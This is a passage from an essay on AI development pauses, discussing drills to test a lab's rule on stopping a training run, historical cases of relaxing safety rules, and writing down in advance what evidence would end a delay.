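Rehearsals are good at finding faults but much worse at making anyone act on them. NASA's rehearsal of the lunar quarantine exposed widespread leaks, but the Moon landing still went ahead on schedule. Companies can also hold a premortem, in which a team imagines a project has already failed and lists the reasons, so people can voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. A more direct exercise would be to raise an unannounced alarm at night and time how long staff take to stop a training run. This would be an easy way to test OpenAI's rule on pausing within 30 minutes.

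Scientists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules and the lunar quarantine after tests found no harm. Both cases support setting conditions for relaxing a rule. Such conditions also address the common fear that a pause will never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power as an example, which the government had meant to be temporary. It also cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that could justify delaying a technology by more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

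There are only two cases, and in both the scientists knew which tests to run. AI researchers do not agree on what evidence would show that a very capable model is safe. But a company can still write down, before a delay begins, which results would end or extend it. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether the company resumed because of what it had learned or because the time was up.
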